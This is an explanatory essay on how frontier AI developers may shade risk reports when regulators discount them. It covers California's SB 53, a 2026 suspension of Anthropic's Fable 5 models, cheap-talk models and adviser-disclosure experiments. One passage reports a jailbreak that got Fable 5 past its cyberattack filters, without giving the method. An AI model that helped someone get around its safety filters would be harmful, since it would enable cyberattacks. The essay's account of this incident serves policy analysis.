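# Strategic reporting when regulators discount AI developers' risk assessments

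## What developers report, and why overseers adjust it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test what each model can do, judge how much harm it could cause, and report some of the results to governments and the public. Nobody outside the company knows as much about the model. The company also stands to gain or lose money and reputation depending on what it reports, so officials have reason to doubt the report. Often they correct for the slant they suspect, reading "low risk" as "probably medium" or discounting claims about what the model can do. Economists call this strategic communication, in which someone with private information and a stake in the outcome reports to someone else who has to act. The correction is hard to get right because the company can anticipate it and write its report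 accordingly.

### What the law requires

Developers mostly report capability evaluations, risk assessments and incidents. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in software or help someone build a biological weapon. A risk assessment estimates how much harm could result, given those abilities and the safeguards around the model, and is sometimes summarized as a rating. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a longer list, which goes beyond current law and also includes near misses, upcoming training runs and failures of a company's own safety procedures.

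The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

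*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, sets fairly concrete reporting duties. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. That summary is confidential and exempt from California's public-records law, so nobody outside government can compare it with other information. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

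Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 prescribes no testing standards or methods but requires developers to follow whatever methods they publish. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the best methods, although European rules tell developers to use "state of the art" ones. Two honest companies could therefore test identical models and report different risks. A less honest company could choose whichever of two defensible methods made its model look safer. This would probably not break SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

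The "trust but verify" thinking behind this arrangement comes from a policy group that Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reasoned that developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on their expertise, but that independent parties must be able to check their claims. They cited historical cases to show why such checks are needed. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with considerable accuracy from the 1970s on, but the company kept describing climate projections as speculative. The group added that it was not suggesting AI companies have the same motives, and noted that many of them have asked for transparency.

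So far, officials have few ways to verify what developers report. Legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 before passing it. The remaining checks are the attorney general's power to seek fines, whistleblower protections, and any outside review a developer chooses to allow, such as those by the nonprofit METR. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate what companies tell it. An official who doubts a quarterly summary and has no way to test it can accept it, ignore it, or mentally adjust it.

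New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

SB 53 does not require approval before a release, so the developer is usually the first to act on an assessment. It can add safeguards, delay the model or withhold it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to the US government and a few dozen companies, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Federal officials have also intervened. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release,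 but stated that this was voluntary and created no licensing requirement. Later that month, the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organizations.

### Two opposite pressures

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed how much a developer can lose when officials decide a model is dangerous. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small set of trusted partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its filters. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source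 close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government never published the order, and the letter gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The fullest public account of the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied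 that the technique was narrow and had found only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The order lasted 18 days. The government let a group of US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised to expand officials' early access to future models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that every model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report.

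An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. A developer whose next model tests close to that bar now has a reason to prefer a result just below it.

This is evidence of an incentive to misreport, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else did so, and even the incentive is open to interpretation. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for not taking the jailbreak seriously. If that was the reason, other developers have more reason to cooperate quickly than to make their models look weak. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. If they were right, other companies have less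 to fear from a high score.

Commercial pressure pushes the other way. That same week, at the launch of Fable 5, an Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the company was "raising the bar on the intelligence of the models" while keeping them safe. Customers and investors want capable models, and in security work a capable model is close to being a dangerous one. Anthropic's post about the lifting of the order shows both pressures. Anthropic wrote there that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique. The claims are compatible because the models have different safeguards, but each also serves the company's interests.

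The chance to influence policy gives developers another reason to play up danger. Kolt and colleagues expected governments to use companies' reports to set priorities and design standards, so an alarming report can help bring about rules for the whole industry. Strict rules may favor large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals. Bommasani and colleagues warned against requirements that unfairly favor incumbents, though SB 53 mostly burdens the biggest firms. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive a developer is acting on, as the dispute over Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos showed.

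### Terms and symbols

Suppose risk is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Real reports are long documents that no single number captures, but the decisions that follow often depend on how dangerous a model seems overall.

The developer knows the true risk, written θ (theta). Strictly, θ is the developer's own best estimate, since nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. It then files a report with a reported risk m. The overseer is whoever acts on that report: a regulator, another part of government, or a body standing in for one. The overseer turns m into an acted-on risk a, and makes its decision as if a were the truth. The adjustment, or discount, is d:

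a = m − d

The discount d is the reported risk minus the risk the overseer acts on. Unlike a discount in the ordinary sense, it can be negative, because an overseer who suspects a company of hiding danger adjusts the reported risk upward. If the company reports 30 and the overseer acts on 40, then d = −10.

Inflation means reporting more risk than the developer believes there is (m > θ), and deflation means reporting less (m < θ). A developer that believes the risk is 30 and reports 30 is therefore truthful, even if the risk later turns out to be 60. The same terms and symbols apply to capability, but a company may want to look both highly capable and perfectly safe, and so inflate its capability figure while deflating its risk figure.

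The developer's lean, b, is the risk figure it would like the overseer to act on minus the true risk, θ. If θ is 40 and the lean is −15, the developer wants the overseer to act on 25. A company that gains from seeming dangerous has a positive lean. The lying cost, c, measures how fast the burden of misreporting grows with the size of the misreport. That burden can come from penalties, damage to reputation, the effort of building a false case, or conscience.

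Economists call a report cheap talk when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check it. In verifiable disclosure, the opposite extreme, a report can leave things out but cannot be false. SB 53 falls somewhere between the two because it bans false statements, which puts some penalty on lying, but its loose rules on method let developers slant much of what they report with little risk.

Overseers can discount a developer's reported risk in at least three ways. The simplest is to shift the level by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, whatever the report. Another is to reduce the weight, w, which is how much the risk the overseer acts on changes when the reported risk changes by one point. An overseer who takes reports at face value uses a weight of 1. One who uses a weight of one half starts from a prior estimate of the risk and moves halfway toward the developer's figure. A third is to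 leave the figure unchanged and move the threshold for approval.

| Form of discount | Rule | Report of 30 | Report of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the level by 10 points | a = m + 10 | acts on 40 | acts on 80 |
| Cut the weight to one half, with a prior view of 50 | a = 50 + ½(m − 50) | acts on 40 | acts on 60 |
| Lower the highest acceptable risk from 50 to 40 | a = m | acts on 30, approves | acts on 70, refuses |

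If the overseer only decides whether to approve a model, a level shift has the same effect as a change in the threshold. Adding 10 points to every report and keeping the limit at 50, for example, is equivalent to believing every report and lowering the limit to 40. The two have different effects when the overseer also uses the figure for a graded decision, such as how many safeguards to demand. Cutting the weight given to reports raises low reports and lowers high ones. If the weight is cut to one half, the developer has to change its report by two points to move the overseer's estimate by one.

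Engineers also move thresholds. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to let through only requests that looked clearly safe, even though this meant blocking many that were probably harmless.

### Rules of thumb and Bayesian corrections

An overseer also has to decide how large the adjustment should be. One option is a heuristic discount, a fixed figure that the overseer chooses in advance, perhaps from experience with other industries, and applies to every report. For example, someone who has read about the tobacco companies might add 10 points to every corporate risk report. That heuristic might be a good one, but it relies on how cigarette makers behaved decades ago and on the assumption of shared motives that Bommasani and colleagues declined to make.

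To make a Bayesian correction, the overseer considers what this particular developer would report at each level of risk the model might have, then works backward from the actual report to the levels that could have produced it. The corrected estimate is a = E[θ | m], the average true risk across all the cases that would have led to the report m, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60, and the developer always reports 10 points too low. A report of 30 then means the true risk is 40. The Bayesian overseer acts on 40, and so does an overseer who adds 10 by habit. Now suppose the developer reports honestly at 20 and 40 but reports 40 when the true risk is 60. A report of 40 is equally likely to mean 40 or 60, so the Bayesian overseer acts on the average, 50, which is again 10 points above the report. A report of 20 is always true and needs no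 correction, but the overseer who adds 10 by habit would still raise it to 30, treating an honest developer with a safe model as if it had understated the risk.

The two approaches also differ when the developer's behavior changes. If the threat of an audit makes the developer stop shading its reports, the Bayesian correction falls to zero once the overseer learns of the change, while the heuristic still adds 10. The developer chooses its report partly by guessing how the overseer will read it, and the overseer's reading depends on what the developer is likely to do. The two strategies are in equilibrium when each is the best reply to the other, so that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone.

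Rules of thumb can still be reasonable, because a Bayesian correction requires the overseer to know how a particular company reports at each level of risk. Little more than a year after SB 53 passed, the record is short. Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian models that revise a risk estimate as new test results and incidents come in, but these models update on evidence about the AI system. An overseer reading a company's report also needs to learn about the company, from a document that the company wrote with the overseer in mind.

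A fixed discount is easier to apply, and a developer can learn it as easily as an official can. Does a developer that expects a discount report more risk than it otherwise would, or less? Under what conditions will it keep reporting what it believes?

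## How a fixed adjustment changes what a developer reports

Suppose the overseer has settled on an adjustment and the developer knows what it is. For example, an official might add 10 points to the risk figure in every company's report, whatever the company does. Only the developer then has a choice to make, and simple algebra gives its best report.

The model below is illustrative, though its parts are standard. Nobody has measured the lean or the lying cost of an AI company, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing the direction of each effect. In the basic model of strategic communication, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, lying has no cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost that rises faster as the lie gets bigger, so the tenth point of exaggeration adds more to the cost than the first. A simple example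 is a cost equal to the square of the distance between the claim and the truth.

### The best reply

The developer chooses its report m to make this total as small as possible:

½(a − θ − b)² + ½c(m − θ)², where a = m − d

The first term is the developer's loss when the overseer acts on a figure other than θ + b, the one the developer wants. The second is the developer's loss from misreporting. If c = 1, a report one point from the truth hurts the developer as much as an outcome one point from the one it wants. The factors of ½ only simplify the algebra.

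If the developer raises its report slightly, the first term changes at the rate m − d − θ − b and the second at the rate c(m − θ). At the best report these two effects cancel out:

(m − d − θ − b) + c(m − θ) = 0

Solving for the size of the misreport gives:

m − θ = (b + d)/(1 + c)

The lean and the discount enter the formula in the same way, so when the regulator subtracts a point from every report, the developer changes its report as if it wanted to look one point more dangerous. A mark-down (positive d) therefore raises reports and a mark-up (negative d) lowers them, whichever way the developer leans.

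Here are five cases for a model whose true risk is 10.

| Developer's lean (b) | Overseer's adjustment | Lying cost (c) | Report | Acted-on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | none | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| −4 | mark-up of 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| −4 | mark-up of 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| −4 | mark-down of 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 | mark-down of 3 | 1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

When the true risk is 10, a developer with a lean of −4 wants the overseer to act on 6. If the overseer takes reports at face value, the developer reports 8, halfway between the true risk and the figure it wants. If the developer expects the overseer to add 3, it would have to report 3 to get the overseer to act on 6. It isn't willing to misreport by that much, so it reports 6.5, halfway between 3 and 10, and the overseer acts on 9.5.

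The mark-up has pushed the report further from the truth, from 2 points off to 3.5, but it has improved the decision because the overseer's own figure is now off by only half a point. (A mark-up of 4 would bring it to exactly 10.) Other readers are less well informed than before. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and an investor or a foreign official who takes the figure at face value would now see 6.5 instead of 8.

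The higher the lying cost c, the less of the adjustment the developer offsets. It offsets a share 1/(1 + c), which is half when c = 1 and a quarter when c = 3. When c = 0, it offsets the whole adjustment by lowering its report one point for each point the overseer adds, so the overseer acts on 6 whether it adds 3 points, 5 points or none.

A developer with no lean wants the overseer to act on the truth, but it still misreports if it expects a discount. Suppose an official believes that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, and takes 3 points off every warning. A company that believes the risk is 10 can see that if it reports 10, the official will act on 7. It reports 11.5 instead, and the official acts on 8.5, which is less accurate than if the company had told the truth and been believed. If the true figure later came out, the company would look like one that exaggerates,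 and the official would feel vindicated.

The developer responds to the discount it expects. If the official talks skeptically in public but copies the developer's figure into the file, the developer still reports 11.5 and the official acts on 11.5.

The formula gives a truthful report only when d = −b. If a developer wants to look 4 points safer than it is, the overseer must mark its report down by 4. When the developer truthfully reports 10, the overseer subtracts 4 and bases the decision on 6, which is the figure the developer wanted, so the developer has no reason to understate the risk. With a fixed adjustment and this kind of payoff, an overseer can get a truthful report from a biased developer only by giving the developer what it wants.

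### Other things a developer might want

All of this assumes that the developer wants the regulator to reach a particular estimate and is worse off if the estimate is higher or lower. Some companies may be in that position, such as one that wants its model to seem capable enough to impress customers but not so capable that regulators intervene. Others want the estimate to be as low as possible, or as high as possible, and would respond to a discount quite differently.

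Suppose each extra point of acted-on risk is worth x to the developer, with x negative for a company that profits from looking safe. The overseer gives the report a weight of w, so one more point in the report is worth xw. The developer keeps shading until the next point of misreporting costs as much as it brings in:

m − θ = xw/c

The developer's report does not depend on the discount d. With a true risk of 10, x = −4, c = 1 and full weight, the developer reports 6 whether the overseer adds 3 points or 30. It dislikes the mark-up but would not benefit from lowering its report to offset it, because it already understates the risk to the point where a bigger lie would hurt it more than help. The whole adjustment therefore reaches the acted-on figure, whereas a developer with a target for that figure and the same c would offset half.

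A lower weight does change this developer's report. If the overseer cuts the weight to one half, each point of shading benefits the developer half as much, and the report moves from 6 to 8. The report is now more accurate, but the overseer uses it less, and at a weight of zero the overseer ignores a completely accurate report.

Giving a developer's report less weight can backfire when the developer has a target. For example, suppose an overseer has a prior view of 50 and gives the report a weight of one half, and the company has no lean and c = 1. If the true risk is 30, a truthful report would lead the overseer to act on 40, so the company's best reply is to report 26, which brings the overseer to 38. If the true risk is 70, the company reports 74. A company that would have told a trusting overseer the truth now exaggerates how far its model's risk is from the overseer's prior view, in both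 directions.

Other developers may care only about passing a test. In June 2026, an administration official described a bar set at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. That bar creates roughly this kind of payoff, because a company gains little more from being far below it than from being just below it.

Suppose approval is worth V and the overseer grants it if the adjusted report is at most T. A developer whose truthful report would pass has no reason to lie. A developer whose truthful report would fail either understates by just enough to pass or doesn't bother. A lie of size L costs ½cL², so the largest one worth telling is:

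L = √(2V/c)

With V = 8 and c = 1, L is 4. If the limit is 50 and the overseer makes no adjustment, models with a true risk of up to 54 are approved, because developers with models between 50 and 54 all report 50. If the overseer instead adds 4 points to every report, only reports of 46 or less pass. A developer whose model has a risk of 50 is just willing to understate it by the 4 points needed. A developer at 51 would have to understate the risk by 5, which would lose it 12.5 and gain it only 8, so it reports 51 and is refused. The overseer therefore approves exactly the models with a true risk of up to 50, as it intended.

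A fixed mark-up leads developers with acceptable models to lie. A developer whose model has a risk between 46 and 50 has to understate it to get an approval that the model merits by the overseer's own standard. A developer at 48 that refuses to lie gets turned down. The mark-up moves the four-point band of false reports from 50–54 down to 46–50 without reducing the amount of lying. Only a smaller prize or a higher lying cost narrows the band. If the lying cost c rises from 1 to 4, the largest worthwhile lie falls from 4 points to 2.

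| What the developer wants | Misreport (m − θ) | Effect of a mark-up | Effect of cutting the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular acted-on figure | (b + d)/(1 + c) at full weight | Lowers the report and partly cancels itself | Can add distortion or reduce it |
| As low (or high) a figure as possible | xw/c | None on the report; the acted-on figure rises by the full amount | Reduces distortion in proportion |
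| An adjusted report of at most T | Just enough to pass if that takes no more than √(2V/c); otherwise none | Moves the range in which developers lie, without narrowing it | Moves the passing mark, unless the overseer's prior view equals T |

Each of these payoffs would produce a different pattern in the reports a regulator receives. If developers have targets, all reports fall after officials start adding points. If they simply want low figures, nothing changes, and an official could wrongly conclude that the reports had been honest. Under a pass-fail rule, reports bunch just below the new passing mark. Honest reports can also bunch there, because a company that sees its model fail may add safeguards until it really does pass.

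A real developer probably has all three motives, in proportions that outsiders can't observe, so it is worth asking whether people who expect a discount actually exaggerate more.

### Advisers who know that the listener is on guard

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on requiring advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest, a popular remedy for biased advice. Advisers know that disclosure invites listeners to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the design and data in detail.

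The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators and showed them six jars of coins worth between about $10 and $27. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser's pay worked.

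Each adviser also made a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The experimenters could therefore compare what advisers wrote with what they believed. The difference is the misreport m − θ in the model, which regulators almost never observe.

Advisers with no conflict suggested values that averaged 82 cents above their private estimates. Those with a hidden conflict went $3.32 above, and disclosing the conflict more than doubled the exaggeration, to $7.10. Estimators who saw the disclosure ended up only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, and that difference could have been due to chance. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who didn't see it.

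Most people underestimate how much money is in a coin jar, so inflated advice often landed close to the true value by accident, and a sensible discount could lead the estimator away from it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments. The dissertation describes one that avoids this problem by using the sale prices of four houses near the university, which participants could judge better. In that experiment, which had 261 participants, each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and each adviser who had to disclose copied out the disclosure by hand.

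| Average result when the adviser gained from high guesses | Coins, hidden | Coins, disclosed | Houses, hidden | Houses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Gap between advice and estimator's guess | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's guess | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
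| Estimator's pay per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

With houses, disclosure led the estimators to mark the advice down by more than twice as much, and this time the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But advisers exaggerated by about $20,000 more, the estimators' guesses stayed far too high, and their pay fell by more than a third.

The direction agrees with the best-reply formula, in which a mark-down raises the report. The size is harder to explain, because in the formula the report rises by d/(1 + c), which is at most the mark-down d. The house advisers added about $20,000 in response to an extra discount of about $14,000. They may have expected a larger discount than they got. The overshoot may also be noise, since the estimators' guesses were not significantly higher with disclosure than without it. The results are also compatible with advisers who only canceled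 the discount, as a developer with no lying cost would.

Another explanation is that disclosure made lying feel more acceptable. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) calls this effect moral licensing, meaning that the adviser feels a listener who has been fairly warned can look after themselves. In the model, disclosure raises the expected discount d and lowers the lying cost c, and both changes increase exaggeration. The follow-up experiments strongly supported this explanation. Participants judged slanted advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

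The evidence for deliberate compensation was more mixed. Among advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group pulled back because they thought a wary listener would dismiss an obviously inflated figure. A fixed adjustment removes this reason for caution, since it takes the same amount off a wild claim as off a plausible one. An overseer who distrusts extreme reports more than moderate ones gives developers a reason to stay moderate.

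Loewenstein and colleagues also raise an objection to their own theory, which is that a self-interested adviser should already have exaggerated as much as was worthwhile before any disclosure. The payoff cases above suggest why disclosure could still lead to more exaggeration. An adviser who gained the same amount from every extra dollar in the estimator's guess would have no reason to react to a fixed discount. But in these experiments, the adviser's pay stopped rising once the guess was $5 too high for a jar, or $50,000 too high for a house. This gave advisers something close to a target, and an adviser with a target has to suggest a higher number to keep hitting it once the estimator starts discounting the advice.

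The experiments support the prediction that people who want a particular outcome and expect a discount will pad their reports. They don't test the more troubling prediction that an unbiased developer will also pad its reports, because the experimenters never warned estimators against an adviser whose interests matched their own. In the house experiment, unconflicted advisers gave almost identical suggestions whether or not they disclosed how their pay worked, at about $204,300 and $204,600, but those disclosures gave estimators a reason to trust them. It would be simple to add a test in which an honest adviser faces a suspicious estimator, and the result would bear directly on how regulators should treat honest companies.

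The dissertation also describes a test of how far people discount a biased suggestion. In it, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions pulled the students' answers toward them, and the warnings had no significant effect. If officials are like these students, they may accept most of the padding that a developer adds to its report to offset an expected discount.

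Officials may well do better than students. Cain expects disclosure to help experienced repeat players who know how much to discount, such as managers in government agencies. Other experiments have found that disclosure works better when listeners can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback, although Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that either is practical in most real settings. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, but argue that the favorable ones often come from designs that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

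Competition may help too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Frontier developers compete for customers, but a regulator can't switch to a more honest company as a client can. It gets practice at interpreting reports because it reads them from the same few firms every quarter, but no one can then tell it the true risk, as an experimenter can by counting the coins at the end of a round.

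### Forecasts that suppliers don't trust

Manufacturers and their suppliers have a similar problem. A manufacturer that forecasts large orders can persuade a supplier to prepare for them. If the orders never come, the supplier bears the loss, so it has reason to discount the forecast, and the manufacturer has reason to inflate it.

Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, studied 3,031 orders from one of the largest chipmakers to 78 companies that built its production equipment, covering September 1999 to July 2001. The chipmaker gave its suppliers forecasts, known as soft orders, two years or more ahead. Soft orders did not commit the chipmaker to buy anything, and only 53% became firm orders. Building a machine took longer than the time between a firm order and the delivery date, so a supplier could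 deliver on time only if it started work based on the forecast.

Suppliers took longer to deliver the next machine when the chipmaker had canceled more of their recent soft orders. The effect was much stronger in a boom, when suppliers had other profitable uses for their factories. The chipmaker, in turn, canceled more of its orders with suppliers that had delivered late.

The study reports the second effect as a 19-percentage-point increase in cancellations for each week of past lateness, which looks far too high. The figure comes from a coefficient of 0.190 in a logit model, where coefficients are not changes in probability, and the study measured lateness in months, not weeks. At the average cancellation rate, this coefficient implies an increase of about five percentage points for each month of lateness. The direction of the result is more reliable than its published size.

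Terwiesch and colleagues interpret the pattern as tit for tat, in which the chipmaker pads its forecasts to punish slow suppliers. The best-reply formula offers a less hostile explanation. A chipmaker that expects a supplier to hold back until it receives a firm order may ask for more than it needs in order to end up with enough. The two motives can't be told apart from order records. A cancellation also doesn't always mean that the chipmaker padded its forecast, since demand for chips can fall and existing machines can be more productive than expected.

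The suppliers also discounted forecasts by delaying work, whereas an overseer's adjustment would be a number. Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated the size of this discount in the same industry in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. The supplier behaved as if a canceled order cost about twice as much as a late delivery, and holding unsold equipment cost about three times as much as a late delivery. It therefore started work very cautiously, which undermined the point of sharing forecasts. An AI regulator can likewise respond to a report it doubts by taking longer to act on it.

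Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011), in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, studied the problem in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the true forecast. The manufacturer's reports in their game were cheap talk, yet manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers built more capacity when they received higher reports. Standard theory predicts instead that such reports carry no information and that suppliers ignore them.

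*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) repeated the hardest version of the test with 90 participants at Michigan and Cornell and got the same result. In the fitted lines, a manufacturer with a middling forecast of 250 units reported about 276 at Michigan and 287 at Cornell. Exaggeration was greatest when the forecast was low, and it disappeared at the top of the range. For each extra unit in the report, suppliers added about 0.6 units of capacity, which corresponds to a weight w of 0.6.

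Distrust explains only part of the suppliers' caution. Unsold capacity was expensive in this game, so a supplier that knew the forecast was exactly 250 would maximize its expected profit by building only 205 units. Given the inflated reports, suppliers built about 212 units at Michigan and 222 at Cornell, so they removed most of the exaggeration but not quite all of it. Neither team varied how heavily suppliers discounted the reports, so these experiments show that lying and discounting occur together, but not that one causes the other.

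They are more informative about the cost of lying. The replication paired participants anonymously and at random in every round, so manufacturers didn't have to protect a reputation or fear punishment. They still held back from claiming the maximum. Some may have worried that a supplier would dismiss an extreme report. Others probably disliked lying, which would put c above zero even where nobody checks.

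## When the overseer's adjustment matches the developer's distortion

An overseer who adjusts reports by a fixed amount may eventually find that the amount is wrong. Suppose it corrects the adjustment each time this happens. Take a developer with a true risk of 10, a lean of −4 and a lying cost of 1. If the overseer trusts the report, the developer reports 8. Once the overseer learns that the developer's reports run 2 points low, it adds 2. The developer expects this and reports 7, which is 3 points low, so the overseer adds 3 and the developer reports 6.5. The changes keep shrinking, and the process settles with the developer reporting 6 and the overseer adding 4.

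### The consistent discount

At the resting point, the discount equals the distortion, so d = m − θ. The developer's best reply to a fixed adjustment was m − θ = (b + d)/(1 + c). Putting d in place of m − θ gives d = (b + d)/(1 + c), and therefore:

d = b/c

With a trusting overseer, the distortion was only b/(1 + c). The amount it grows as the overseer learns depends on the lying cost. The table shows how many points a developer with a lean of −4 understates its risk by during this process.

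| Lying cost (c) | Overseer trusts reports | After one correction | After two corrections | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| ¼ | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | none |

At the resting point the overseer acts on the true risk, whatever it is. The developer has gained nothing by understating, yet it still pays the cost of doing so, which is ½c(b/c)², or b²/(2c). With b = −4 and c = 1 this comes to 8. If the cost consists of staff time spent on building a favorable case, or of damage to the company's good name, it is a pure waste, because the decision is the same as if the developer had told the truth and the overseer had believed it. (A fine is different, since the state receives the money.)

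The developer would be better off if it could promise to report plainly and be believed, but it can't achieve this alone. Suppose it reports its true risk of 10 while the overseer still adds 4. The overseer acts on 14, which is 8 points above the figure the developer wants, so the developer's loss is ½ × 8² = 32. If it reports 6 as expected, the overseer acts on 10, and the developer loses 8 from the unwanted decision and 8 from the lie, for a total of 16. An honest report would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Kartik compares this trap to Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers pay for schooling that teaches them nothing because employers would think less of them without it.

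A developer can benefit from harsher penalties for lying. If the overseer trusts reports, raising c from 1 to 4 increases the developer's total loss from 4 to 6.4, because shading is penalized more heavily. If the overseer has learned to correct reports, the same change cuts the loss from 16 to 10, because everyone expects less shading and the developer has to do less of it. A company that regulators distrust therefore has a selfish reason to support strict rules against false reports.

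The distortion grows only if the developer has a specific target for the figure the overseer acts on. If the developer wants that figure to be as low as possible, a mark-up doesn't change its report, so a single correction is enough.

### Free lies leave only categories

When c = 0, the reports in the bottom row of the table never settle. Each time the overseer adds 4 points, the developer takes off 4 more, until the reports hit the end of the scale and become meaningless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the informed party can still convey some information, but in every equilibrium it reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

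The standard example uses a scale from 0 to 1 on which every level of risk is equally likely. Let the lean be −0.1, so the developer wants the overseer to act on a figure 0.1 below the truth. Suppose its report can convey either "lower risk" or "higher risk", with the boundary at some level t. The overseer's best estimate is the middle of the range, which is t/2 after "lower" and (1 + t)/2 after "higher". A developer whose risk is exactly t must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise developers just on one side of the boundary would switch. The figure it wants, t − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

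t − 0.1 = t/2 + ¼

This gives t = 0.7. The overseer acts on 0.35 after a report of lower risk and on 0.85 after a report of higher risk. A developer with a risk of 0.8 would like the overseer to act on 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports higher risk even though it would face no penalty for lying.

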